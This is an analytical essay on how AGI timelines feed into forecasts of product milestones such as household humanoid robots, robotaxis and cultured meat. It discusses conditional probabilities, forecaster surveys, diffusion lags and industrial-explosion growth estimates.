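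Different wordings produced very different dates. For "advanced AI", which had to pass tests of conversation, expert knowledge, programming and an Atari game, the superforecasters' median date was 2060. Hadshar explains that this definition included only some of Metaculus's criteria for general AI, although 80,000 Hours describes the two definitions as the same. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 AI would be a cheap and full substitute for human labor, or would transform the world as profoundly.

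Some answers to the later survey were also inconsistent. The median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100. The second probability should be at least as high as the first, because the longer period includes the shorter one. Hadshar also notes that respondents had no incentive for accuracy and did not discuss their answers. For these reasons, the survey's figures are a weak basis for anyone's F(x).

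### From timelines to household robots

The next table shows the formula's results for these timelines, with an 8-year lag and the same p and q as before. Most of the F(2037) values are approximate because they are straight-line estimates between published figures.

| Timeline | F(2037) | Milestone by 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 superforecasters, Bostrom question | 8% | 15% |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 17% | 20% |
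| Metaculus, general AI, October 2025 | 59% | 45% |
| Metaculus, general AI, October 2026 | 77% | 56% |

One year of changes on Metaculus raised the milestone's probability by about 11 percentage points, although p, q and L stayed the same. The difference between Metaculus and LEAP is about 36 points.

Part of that difference comes from the definitions, which should also affect the other inputs. AGI in the Metaculus sense can already control robots to some extent, so the remaining lag might be fairly short. AGI in the LEAP sense needs no physical skill, so robot makers might still have to make robots dexterous. An L chosen for one definition may not fit an F based on the other.

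Recent accuracy somewhat favors the shorter timelines. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had done better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. LEAP's forecasts for 2026 also look slow. In the spring, its experts expected that by the end of the year the best AI would have an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

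However, these errors are correlated. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that some specialists see the underestimates from 2022 to 2026 as one large mistake, after which forecasts could return to normal accuracy. A year and a half of fast progress is also weak evidence of whether the hardest parts of AGI will take two years or twenty.

Uncertainty about the lag lowers the forecast. Suppose a forecaster accepts the October 2026 Metaculus timeline but considers lags of 8, 15 and 20 years equally likely. The milestone's probability is 56% with an 8-year lag, about 40% with a 15-year lag and 10% with a 20-year lag, for an average of about 35%. Uncertainty about deployment then cancels nearly half of the increase that AGI would otherwise bring.

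The formula can also reveal what a low forecast implies. Take a person who gives AGI a 70% chance by 2037 and the milestone only a 10% chance by 2045. If they put p at 5%, then

q = (0.10 − 0.05 × 0.30) / 0.70 ≈ 12%.

This person believes that humanoid robots would probably not be in a tenth of American homes even after eight or more years of AGI. That might be right, but it needs an argument about factories, prices or demand. Past adoption times alone are not enough evidence, because they come from a world without AGI.

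### The "rapid progress" question

LEAP's figure of 23% for rapid AI progress by 2030 is neither an F nor a q, because it is an expected vote share, which titotal distinguished from a probability. The two can differ widely. Someone who sees a 51% chance of an unmistakable AI explosion by 2030, and a 49% chance of almost no progress, should expect the share choosing "rapid" to be either nearly 100% or nearly zero. Their median for the share is close to 100%, while their average is about 51%. The survey did not record the probabilities behind the answer.

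Critics also objected to the scenarios. Panelists had to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress, with no separate option for less progress than the slow scenario. Even that scenario was ambitious. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable household robot until 2032.

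One of the LEAP report's authors replied that panelists were to pick the best match, so a world with less progress than the slow scenario would still count as slow. He added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. His reply explains how panelists could answer with no option below slow, but the label "slow" may still have changed what they regarded as normal. The scenarios also described what AI could do and explicitly excluded adoption, so a forecaster with a correct probability of rapid progress would still have to estimate how many households would buy robots.

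### How AGI could make a milestone less likely

So far q has been higher than p, but AGI could also prevent a milestone. An estimate of q should therefore cover several kinds of future. The following invented figures show how q could come to 70% for household humanoids if AGI arrives by 2037.

| What happens after AGI | Chance | Milestone's chance in that case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies make and sell cheap, capable robots | 75% | 90% | 67.5% |
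| Governments ban or tightly restrict home robots | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Other machines or services make humanoids pointless | 10% | 15% | 1.5% |
| A catastrophe ends ordinary household life | 5% | 0% | 0% |

If someone gave these four futures chances of 0%, 40%, 10% and 50%, q would be only 5.5%. With p still at 10%, a shorter AGI timeline would lower the milestone's probability, from about 9% at F(2037) = 20% to about 7% at F(2037) = 70%.

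People disagree widely about the size of the catastrophe term. On Metaculus, 168 forecasters gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. Lifland and colleagues think AI companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher share human goals, and they want an industry-wide pause. TheZvi calls it unlikely but realistic that humanity could lose control of its future during 2027. The people with the shortest timelines are often the most worried, so their forecasts for ordinary products may not be the highest. Someone with an F(2037) of 95% and a q of 45% would give the household milestone a 43% chance, less than the 52% of the forecaster with a 70% chance of AGI and a q of 70%.

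A government ban on developing AGI would lower F, while a ban on home robots that still allowed AGI would lower q. A pause in AI development might leave today's robot makers free to continue, but a ban on home robots would block the milestone whatever AI could do. Short timelines can also make a pause more likely, since people who expect AGI soon have more reason to ask for one.

Even without a disaster, AGI could make some milestones pointless. Suppose the milestone is that 15% of American adults commute to work by robotaxi. On Metaculus, 28 forecasters expected only 39.7% of the US working-age population to have jobs five years after AGI, compared with roughly 60% in recent years. Better AI would improve the cars, but fewer people would have a commute. If the milestone had a 40% chance without AGI in time (p) and a 15% chance with it (q), a 70% chance of AGI in time would give the milestone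 a 23% chance overall, and a 20% chance of AGI would give it 35%. The 28 forecasts varied widely, with the middle half between 17.7% and 55.6%, so even the direction of this effect is uncertain for many products.

### If AGI does not arrive

A forecaster who estimates p by imagining the world they expect and removing only AGI will usually set p too high for products that depend on AI. This is because if AGI hasn't arrived by the deadline, AI has probably fallen short of expectations in other ways too.

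Suppose that fast, medium and slow AI progress start out equally likely. The table shows how those chances would change if AGI had not arrived by 2037. All figures are invented.

| AI progress | Chance at the start | Chance of no AGI by 2037 | Chance after learning there is no AGI | Milestone's chance without AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 33% | 5% | 3% | 30% |
| Medium | 33% | 50% | 33% | 15% |
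| Slow | 33% | 95% | 63% | 5% |

The last column averages about 17% when weighted by the starting chances and 9% when weighted by the chances after the news. The right value for p is 9%, because the formula uses p only in worlds where AGI has not arrived.

This also means people with different timelines should not have the same p. For someone almost certain of AGI by 2037, its absence would be a big surprise and suggest that something had gone badly wrong with AI. Someone who expected slow progress would learn little from it. If the short-timeline forecaster from the first example lowers p to 4% and the long-timeline one raises it to 12%, their answers become 50% and 24%. The adjustment reduces their disagreement only slightly.

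The probability of a milestone also depends on why AGI has not arrived. If AI systems cannot learn to act reliably, household robots will probably be unreliable too. If governments have paused the largest AI projects, companies might still improve robots with existing methods. A war or a long recession could stop progress on both AGI and robots.

Two things limit the reduction in p. First, AGI might arrive between T − L and T, too late for the full lag to pass by T but early enough to help somewhat. On the LEAP experts' timeline, that would happen in about one in six of the worlds without AGI by 2037. Second, some products hardly depend on AI. The cost of growing animal cells might be nearly the same whether or not AI disappointed. The cultured meat panel assumed no transformative AI, and this made p easier to estimate, but its answers still left out F and q.

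### Outcomes in which scores no longer matter

Forecasters who want a good score may give too little weight to futures in which nobody will care about scores. If humans went extinct, nobody who had predicted it could collect a prize. Even if AGI goes well, money or a reputation for forecasting might be worth much less.

The size of this effect is easy to work out for the Brier score. Suppose a forecaster cares about their score only w times as much in worlds where AGI arrives by T − L as in other worlds. The answer that gives them the best expected result is

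[w × q × F + p × (1 − F)] / [w × F + (1 − F)],

where F is short for F(T − L). If w is 1, this is the ordinary formula. With F = 70%, q = 70%, p = 10% and w = ¼, it gives 32%, well below the honest answer of 52%. If w is zero, it gives 10%, exactly as if AGI were impossible. For a milestone that AGI would make less likely, the same habit would push the forecast too high.

It is hard to tell how much real forecasters do this. Many people answer questions out of interest and try to give their true beliefs. But nobody could lose points by giving too low a forecast for extinction on Metaculus, so the 1% forecast there deserves less trust than a 1% forecast about, say, next year's robot sales.

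Slow payoffs cause a related problem even without AGI. Astral Codex Ten points out that gamblers do not want to wait fifty years for their winnings, or researchers for their data. For its long-range questions, the 2022 tournament used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. The organizers can then pay out within months instead of waiting until 2100. But a forecaster who suspects that everyone else is ignoring AGI earns more by ignoring it too.

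### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A company deciding whether to build a factory for robot parts does not know whether AGI will arrive by 2037. It needs the unconditional P because the factory has to pay off across all the possible futures. Someone who wants to know how common household robots will be in 2045 also needs the unconditional P.

Conditional forecasts are more useful when a decision matters in only one kind of future, as Zhang argued for donors to cultured meat research. They also help when readers disagree about AGI, because each reader can put their own F into a report that gives p, q and L. A report that gives only "35%" is hard to use for a reader whose timeline differs from the report's.

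Conditional forecasts can also show which events are worth watching. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people about what would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight forecasters, seven of them certified superforecasters, estimated how likely each event was and how they would update their extinction forecasts if it did or did not happen. An event scored highly only if it was reasonably likely and would change those forecasts substantially.

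For household robots, a simple version of this measure is the average change in P from learning whether AGI arrives by T − L:

expected change = 2 × F × (1 − F) × (q − p).

In the first example, it is 25 points for the forecaster with F = 70% and 19 points for the one with F = 20%. At F = 1% it would be about 1 point, so a forecaster with very long timelines has little reason to study AGI closely when predicting robot sales.

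McCaslin and colleagues found that their questions with a 2030 deadline were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting sites. For these forecasters, knowing when machines would match human intelligence was a poor guide to extinction risk. The question about that date had 0.14% of the maximum possible value, compared with 6.34% for one about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. The sample was tiny, and the forecasters made many of their estimates quickly. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an AGI date is informative about everything AGI could affect.

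Estimating q well is difficult for both people and AI forecasters. According to Astral Codex Ten, specialized AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional ones. Specialists at the Forecasting Research Institute said that an AI told to assume fast timelines raises all its AI-related estimates without working out the implications. A person asked to "assume AGI in 2035" could easily do the same.

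One safeguard is to estimate the four possible combinations separately. For the forecaster who gives AGI by 2037 a 70% chance, the estimates are 49% for AGI and the milestone, 21% for AGI without the milestone, 3% for the milestone without AGI, and 27% for neither. The four must add up to 100%, and to estimate the second, the forecaster has to explain how AGI could exist for eight years while few homes have a humanoid.

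Even accurate values of p and q do not measure how much AGI would *cause* robots to spread. A world that gets AGI by 2037 probably also has more investment, more computer chips and better robot software, some of which would have helped robots spread even without AGI. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point with elections, where a bad economy might follow a party's victory because it began before the vote and helped the party win. This does not matter for predicting robot ownership, because the formula needs only the probabilities. But a government that wanted to know how much a pause in AI development would delay household robots could not simply use the difference between p and q.

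## How fast physical goods could spread after AGI

To use an AGI timeline, forecasters also need to estimate how long deployment would take after AGI, and researchers' estimates differ by decades. Researchers who expect a short lag mostly calculate how fast machines could make more machines, while those who expect a long one look at how slowly people and organizations have adapted to new technology.

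### The argument for decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for a long lag in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think AI will spread as earlier general-purpose technologies did, including electricity and the internet, which they also consider "normal." They treat diffusion as the last of three stages, after *invention* (developing new AI methods) and *innovation* (developing products that use them). In an example from a review in the law journal Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool.

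Different things slow each stage. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, points to a big gap between models and products, because tests of a model do not show whether a product built on it is useful. A company that buys the product then has to change its way of working, usually by trial and error, and in dangerous fields regulators want evidence of safety first. If AGI is one more invention, most of this work will remain when it arrives.

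Their main historical example is the electric motor. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, electricity did little for factory productivity, because owners had mostly replaced steam engines with electric motors and changed little else. The gains came when they redesigned their buildings around production lines and trained workers differently.

Narayanan and Kapoor also use recent examples. The hospital software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in hospitals. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Driverless cars illustrate the limit on learning from use, because developers discover rare dangers by driving but cannot put thousands of unsafe cars on the road to learn faster.

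In all these cases, people had to make the changes needed to use the technology. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but AGI might be able to, and most objections to the argument start from this difference. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor are too quick to conclude from gradual effects that AI resembles past technologies, since the effects could be gradual only at first.

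Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, raises two further objections in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He expects AGI to enter the economy more like a wave of skilled workers than like cars or trains, and he notes that people adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. He also argues that slow diffusion can only delay rapid growth. Since nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, he considers a few years of slow diffusion "a rounding error".

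In a September 2025 companion guide, Narayanan and Kapoor replied to critics that meaningful integration takes time even when everyone has instant access to a tool, according to daily.dev's summary, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. The figures on working hours support them, at least for the AI of 2024. Binder's second objection also assumes that diffusion takes only a few years, which is the point in dispute. Even a delay of a few years can matter a lot for a milestone with a deadline.

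His first objection is stronger. A firm that hires an experienced accountant doesn't need decades to learn how to use one, but it does need to know who is liable for the accountant's mistakes. For AI, that question may take longer to settle than any technical one.

Learning from use may be quicker for household robots than the example of driverless cars suggests. If n robot-years pass without a serious accident, we can be 95% confident that the accident rate is below about 3/n per robot-year. Showing that a robot causes fewer than one serious accident per 10,000 robot-years therefore takes about 30,000 robot-years without one. A hundred robots would need 300 years to provide this evidence, while 30,000 robots would need one year. The wait therefore depends on whether regulators allow tens of thousands of robots into homes before the evidence exists. A major change to the robot could also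 restart the count.

### Ten times the output from human workers

In *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar ask how much the physical economy could produce if cognitive work became cheap and abundant. They call it a "rough research note" and warn that they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

Davidson and Hadshar expect physical output to rise even before robots are good enough to replace people. Workers could wear cameras and microphones so that AI can watch and advise them, and AI could plan the work of whole factories. They estimate the increase in output by multiplying three gains.

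| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organizations | about 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm |
| More manual workers | about 2 | A guess at the effect of office workers changing jobs |

The product is 12, which *The Industrial Explosion* rounds to about 10. A shorter version of the paper says this could happen within a few years.

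This estimate is probably too high. Top firms are more productive partly because they employ better workers, so the first two gains overlap. Top firms may also have better machines, which AI advice alone would not provide. Producing ten times as much would also take far more steel, cement and electricity, even if AI directed the work.

Even a smaller gain would matter for robots. Humanoid production would have to double 9.7 times from its 2025 level to reach 13.5 million robots a year, and a tenfold rise would account for 3.3 of those doublings. Human workers directed by AI could achieve that tenfold rise before any robot could run a factory.

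### Robots that build robots

The next stage begins when robots can do all the physical work of making more robots, including work in mines, power plants and machine shops. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long such a system would take to double. For both estimates, they assume today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control it.

The first compares what factories produce in a year with what the factories themselves are worth. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value took the form of new buildings and equipment,

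doubling time = 5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and rushing costs extra, but they think this effect is small. The calculation also leaves out human labor, which makes up very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, but they expect running factories day and night to more than make up for that. They also think very capable AI managers could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less.

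The last adjustment has the largest effect and the least evidence behind it. The calculation also leaves out compounding and wear. If manufacturers reinvested continuously, the doubling time would fall from 2.1 years to 1.4, but replacing worn-out machines would lengthen it.

The second method asks how long a humanoid would take to earn its own cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night does three times the hours, and Davidson and Hadshar assume that it is also twice as productive per hour:

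$40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year.

They put the price of a humanoid robot at about $100,000, so one that generates $240,000 a year would pay for itself in five months.

They consider the five-month estimate too simple. The $100,000 includes a small charge for factory space, because owners spread the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, new factories would have to pay for themselves in one year, making the charge ten times as large. With a two-year doubling time, the charge would be only five times as large, and the robot would earn $480,000 over the two years, enough to cover the higher cost. A five-month doubling time would also require building factories in weeks. These corrections lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI labor in design and management might then halve the cost of a robot, which brings their estimate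 back to about a year or less. They give this method less weight than the first.

(Their summary table has both ratios upside down, although the worked figures are the right way up.)

Davidson and Hadshar say in the main text that the first doublings might take about a year, but their appendix ends with "a few years". The 9.7 doublings would take about ten years at one year per doubling and 29 years at three, and the longer figure is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. For comparison, the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, and solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each at some point doubled in about two.

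Growth could also accelerate as robots become cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from the history of other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If the first three doublings took a year each, the next three took six months each, and so on, production would complete the 9.7 doublings in a little over five years. Davidson and Hadshar base their upper limit on speed on animals, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These examples show that such speeds are physically possible, but they are weak evidence about the machines anyone will build within a decade of AGI.

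### Binder's input-output tables

Binder reached a similar doubling time from much more detailed data. His first premise is that AGI could control robots. An AI that can do every remote job, including mechanical engineering and animation, must already be good at spatial reasoning and at predicting how objects move. He argues that robot hardware is good enough, because people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s and, more recently, to perform surgery.

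This argument is persuasive for factories, where engineers can redesign a task to suit a simple gripper, but less so for homes. Surgical robots are expensive and built for a narrow purpose, and nobody will redesign every kitchen in America to suit a robot.

The second premise is that robot labor would be cheap. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock, replacing labor that costs $30 an hour, would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Binder's robot pays for itself sooner than Davidson and Hadshar's mainly because it costs less than a third as much.

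To find out how fast an economy of such robots could grow, Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses input-output tables, which are government statistics on what each industry buys from the others. Aluminum smelters, for example, buy ore and electricity, and aircraft makers buy aluminum. Other tables record how much equipment each industry owns and how quickly it wears out.

An economy with a single product illustrates the method. Suppose that making $1.00 of the product each year uses up $0.40 of it and requires $0.90 of equipment, also made of the product, of which 7% wears out every year (all invented). After paying for inputs, $0.60 is left. Replacing worn-out equipment takes about $0.06, which leaves $0.54 for expansion:

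growth rate = 0.54 / 0.90 = 60% a year.

If reinvestment is continuous, the economy doubles in about 14 months. Binder does the same for 398 industries at once. For each product,

output = amount used to make other products + replacement of worn-out equipment + growth rate × equipment required.

The highest growth rate at which every industry's accounts balance is the *von Neumann growth rate*, named after the mathematician John von Neumann. The calculation assumes that nobody consumes anything. Binder then adds complications one at a time. The table gives his growth rates as doubling times in years.

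| Assumption, added to those above it | Factories keep today's hours | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers replace workers at a cost | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy need more equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Building and delivery take time | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The best-known result, yearly doubling, comes from the upper rows. Consumption alone makes doubling take roughly twice as long, and an economy that kept today's factory hours would take three years to double. That is still much faster than an economy growing at 2.5% a year, which takes 28 years.

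In Binder's original analysis, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years at today's factory hours, though he writes in a later essay that such an increase would not affect growth significantly. The cost of chips is uncertain because nobody knows how much computing power an AGI worker would need. Binder uses an estimate of the human brain's computing power that could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

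Some of his assumptions make the estimate too low. He allows no new technology after AGI and no change in production methods. Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he lets producers choose methods better suited to a robot economy, including some from the past, and the doubling time falls to between four and eight months before accounting for consumption.

### The first doubling

These growth rates apply to an economy that has already reorganized for growth. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output today and would make up about 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Construction would rise from under 5% to nearly 20%. The present economy makes too many consumer goods and services, and too few machines that make other machines, to grow this fast.

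Binder therefore models the transition separately, using a simpler table of 71 industries. He finds that electricity generation would take about four years to double and about two more to double again. Growth would be slow at first because the industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years.

A family that wants a robot might not benefit at once. Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, which would at first raise the prices of physical goods. A robot that can earn $260,000 a year in a factory is worth far more there than doing laundry in a home. Households would get large numbers of robots only after factories had enough, or if companies made a cheaper model for home use.

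Epoch AI's study of robot production suggests that Binder's figure of tens of millions is not absurd. Epoch AI considered it plausible that annual output would reach at least 5 million humanoids three years after a surge in demand, even with human engineers and workers running the expansion.

### What Binder leaves out

One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that production of advanced computer chips would be hard to double every year, because chipmaking is complex and suppliers take a long time to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but he acknowledged that he had not investigated the question in detail and that a shortage could be hidden inside a larger industry. This is a weakness of input-output tables, because a single scarce machine can stop production even if it accounts for a tiny share of spending.

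Another reader pointed out, and Binder agreed, that solar power needs far more than the four hours of battery storage in Binder's model. The modeled economy would eventually need another source of energy because oil would run short after the economy had grown a few times over. Using solar panels and four-hour batteries would raise the doubling time from under 11 months to about 18, before accounting for construction delays and consumption, and more storage would lengthen it further.

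A third reader asked who would buy all the output, arguing that people can use only so many cars, so growth should slow to the rate at which they want more things. Other commenters answered that the owners of the machines might keep expanding for their own purposes, such as an arms race. The reader considered these special cases. The objection is sound for household goods, since an arms race would produce a huge number of robots without putting any in homes.

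Binder argues that even if some tasks resist automation, this will slow growth less than people think. If humans still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labor ran short. This estimate holds if workers can switch easily, but not if only a few people are allowed to do the remaining task, such as approving a new machine for sale.

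The broadest criticism comes from a forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder. The user commented that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says "very little about its likelihood". Binder partly concedes this by describing full automation as an assumption. His figures are a limit on how fast an economy could grow if its owners wanted it to.

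### What economists expect

Most economists expect far less. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

Karger and colleagues report that the median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, above the 2.0% and 1.7% typical of official and private forecasts for the medium and long run. The survey then asked people to assume rapid progress, with AI surpassing humans at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Under that assumption, economists predicted 3.5% growth by 2050, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). The experts as a whole predicted around 4%.

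| Forecast | Growth per year | Years for the economy to double |
|---|---|---|
| Median, no assumption about AI | 2.5% | 28 |
| Economists, assuming rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 20 |
| All experts, assuming rapid AI progress | about 4% | 18 |
| Binder, day-and-night factories, with consumption | about 38% | 2.2 |

Assuming rapid progress therefore adds roughly 1 to 1.5 percentage points to growth, though the figures compared may not cover the same years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, so it adds only about 0.14 × 1 = 0.14 points to expected growth.

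The expected effect on work is larger. The share of American adults who had a job or were looking for one was 62.6% in 2025. For 2050, economists predicted 59.2% with slow AI progress, 57.0% with moderate progress and 55.0% with rapid progress, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. Predictions for rapid progress ranged from 45.5% to 61.0%, so some economists expected almost no change even then.

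To find the source of the disagreement, Karger and colleagues divided the variance in forecasts into a part between scenarios for AI progress and a part within them. Marginal Revolution reports that 5.2% of the variance was between scenarios. Nearly all of it would have been if people disagreed only about how fast AI will improve. Experts mainly disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Learning when AGI will arrive might therefore settle surprisingly little, because people would still disagree about how likely a given milestone would be after AGI and how long it would take.

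The economists and Binder were answering slightly different questions. The economists considered AI that surpasses people at "many" tasks, which still leaves others for humans, while Binder assumes that machines do all the work of producing goods. He argues that a forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation won't happen, and he accepts that such a forecast may be correct. He also measures physical output without converting it into GDP, because the prices of goods that machines make in huge quantities would collapse.

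A single product can spread quickly without an industrial explosion, as television did after the Second World War. Robots for a tenth of American households would cost about $270 billion at $20,000 each, less than 1% of annual US GDP. Household robots could therefore spread within ten years of AGI even if economists are right about growth.

### Four kinds of product

AGI would remove some limits on a product much faster than others, and the limits on supply often differ from the limits on use.

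| Kind of product | Example | Main limits on supply | Main limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Bookkeeping program | Computing power | Time for companies to change how they work |
| Licensed service | Medical diagnosis | Computing power | Licenses, liability and proof of safety |
| Manufactured good | Household humanoid | Factories, parts and energy | Price, safety rules and demand from families |
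| Biological product | Cultured meat | Bioreactors and the growth of cells | Approval, bans and taste |

Binder's doubling times hardly matter for bookkeeping software, because copying it requires no new factory. A company could replace its bookkeeping system within months of AGI if its managers trusted the new one. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about organizations is most relevant here, although AGI could do much of the work of installing and checking its own software.

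AI medical diagnosis might need no more equipment than AI bookkeeping, but it would probably spread more slowly because someone has to license the system and accept responsibility when a patient dies. Robotaxis have similar problems and also need cars and depots.

The industrial estimates matter most for manufactured goods. But they describe supply, so they give the shortest possible lag for a product that people want and can legally buy.

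### AI and cultured meat

Cultured meat faces nearly every kind of obstacle. *AI and Cultivated Meat*, a report for Rethink Priorities (Moulange and McAuliffe, 2026), examines which of these AI could ease. It shows which obstacles depend least on better science, but it doesn't estimate the lag after AGI, because it looks about five years ahead and assumes no AGI in that time.

Moulange and McAuliffe expect AI to help most with biology. For example, a company might have to choose which 100 of 1,000 possible recipes to test for the liquid in which cells grow, and AI can pick the most informative ones. Moulange and McAuliffe found few companies doing this, partly because the necessary data are scarce or secret. Cells may still need days to grow, but AI can plan the next experiment during that time.

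Production equipment is a larger problem. By one estimate that Moulange and McAuliffe cite, supplying just 0.3% of the world's meat in 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the pharmaceutical industry's present bioreactor capacity. They found little sign that AI was making bioreactors cheaper. An economy that doubled its output of machinery every year or two would quickly overcome this shortage, since even a 44-fold increase takes only about five and a half doublings.

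Approval is harder to speed up. Asked to choose at a 2026 conference, most company leaders on a panel picked fast approval over a 100,000-liter bioreactor or a massive drop in the cost of the growth liquid. Moulange and McAuliffe estimate that AI could cut 6 to 12 months from a process of about two and a half years if it halved both the time companies spend on applications and the time officials spend reviewing the evidence. They consider both assumptions optimistic. A human official would still have to sign the decision.

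An approval also usually covers one product made in one way. A company that changes its cells or its recipe may have to apply again, which slows the repeated improvements that normally make a product cheaper. This problem could get worse after AGI, because scientists might find a better recipe every week while each approval still took a year or more.

Better technology has little effect on bans. By June 2026, eight American states with about 75 million people had banned the sale of cultured meat, at least temporarily. In the European Union, four countries that together have more than 35% of the population can block the approval of a new food. Campaigners could use AI to oppose the bans, but the meat industry could also use it to defend them.

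Even where cultured meat is legal, people may not buy it. Surveys are a poor guide to whether they will. In one study, 59% of the meals people chose hypothetically were meat-free, compared with 36% of actual sales. If AI made everyone richer, some people might buy more cultured meat and others more steak. Livestock farmers could also use AI to cut their costs.

The closure of Believer Meats shows that regulatory approval and a large factory may not be enough for a product to spread. The company had approval from both American food regulators and had built a plant that could produce 12,000 tonnes a year. But Moulange and McAuliffe report that it went into bankruptcy in December 2025 amid claims that it still owed $34 million for building work.

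### Getting robots from factories into homes

Binder argues that regulation could slow an industrial explosion but would rarely stop it, because if one state or country refused the robots, another would accept them and become much richer. This is a good argument about world output but a much weaker one about adoption in American homes. A family in a state that bans household robots can't legally own one, even if a factory in the next state makes millions. Some states already ban cultured meat, although a state would be more tempted to lift a ban on a product that would make it rich.

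As a rough calculation, suppose that the world makes 20 million robots in the fifth year after AGI and that output then doubles annually. Suppose also that one robot in twenty goes to an American home that has none (an invented share). American homes would get 1 million robots in the fifth year, then 2 million, 4 million and 8 million, and the total would pass 13.5 million during the eighth year. If factories and armies took more of the robots and only one in a hundred reached an American home, the total would not pass 13.5 million until early in the eleventh year.

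These lags assume that families want the robots and are allowed to own them. Approval doesn't necessarily add to the lag, because regulators can test robots while companies build factories. If testing took three years, it would finish before large numbers of robots were available, and the lag would still be about eight years. If testing took ten years, robots would be plentiful by the time families could buy them. The lag would then be about 11 or 12 years if demand was strong, and most of it would come from testing rather than from how fast robots can build robots.
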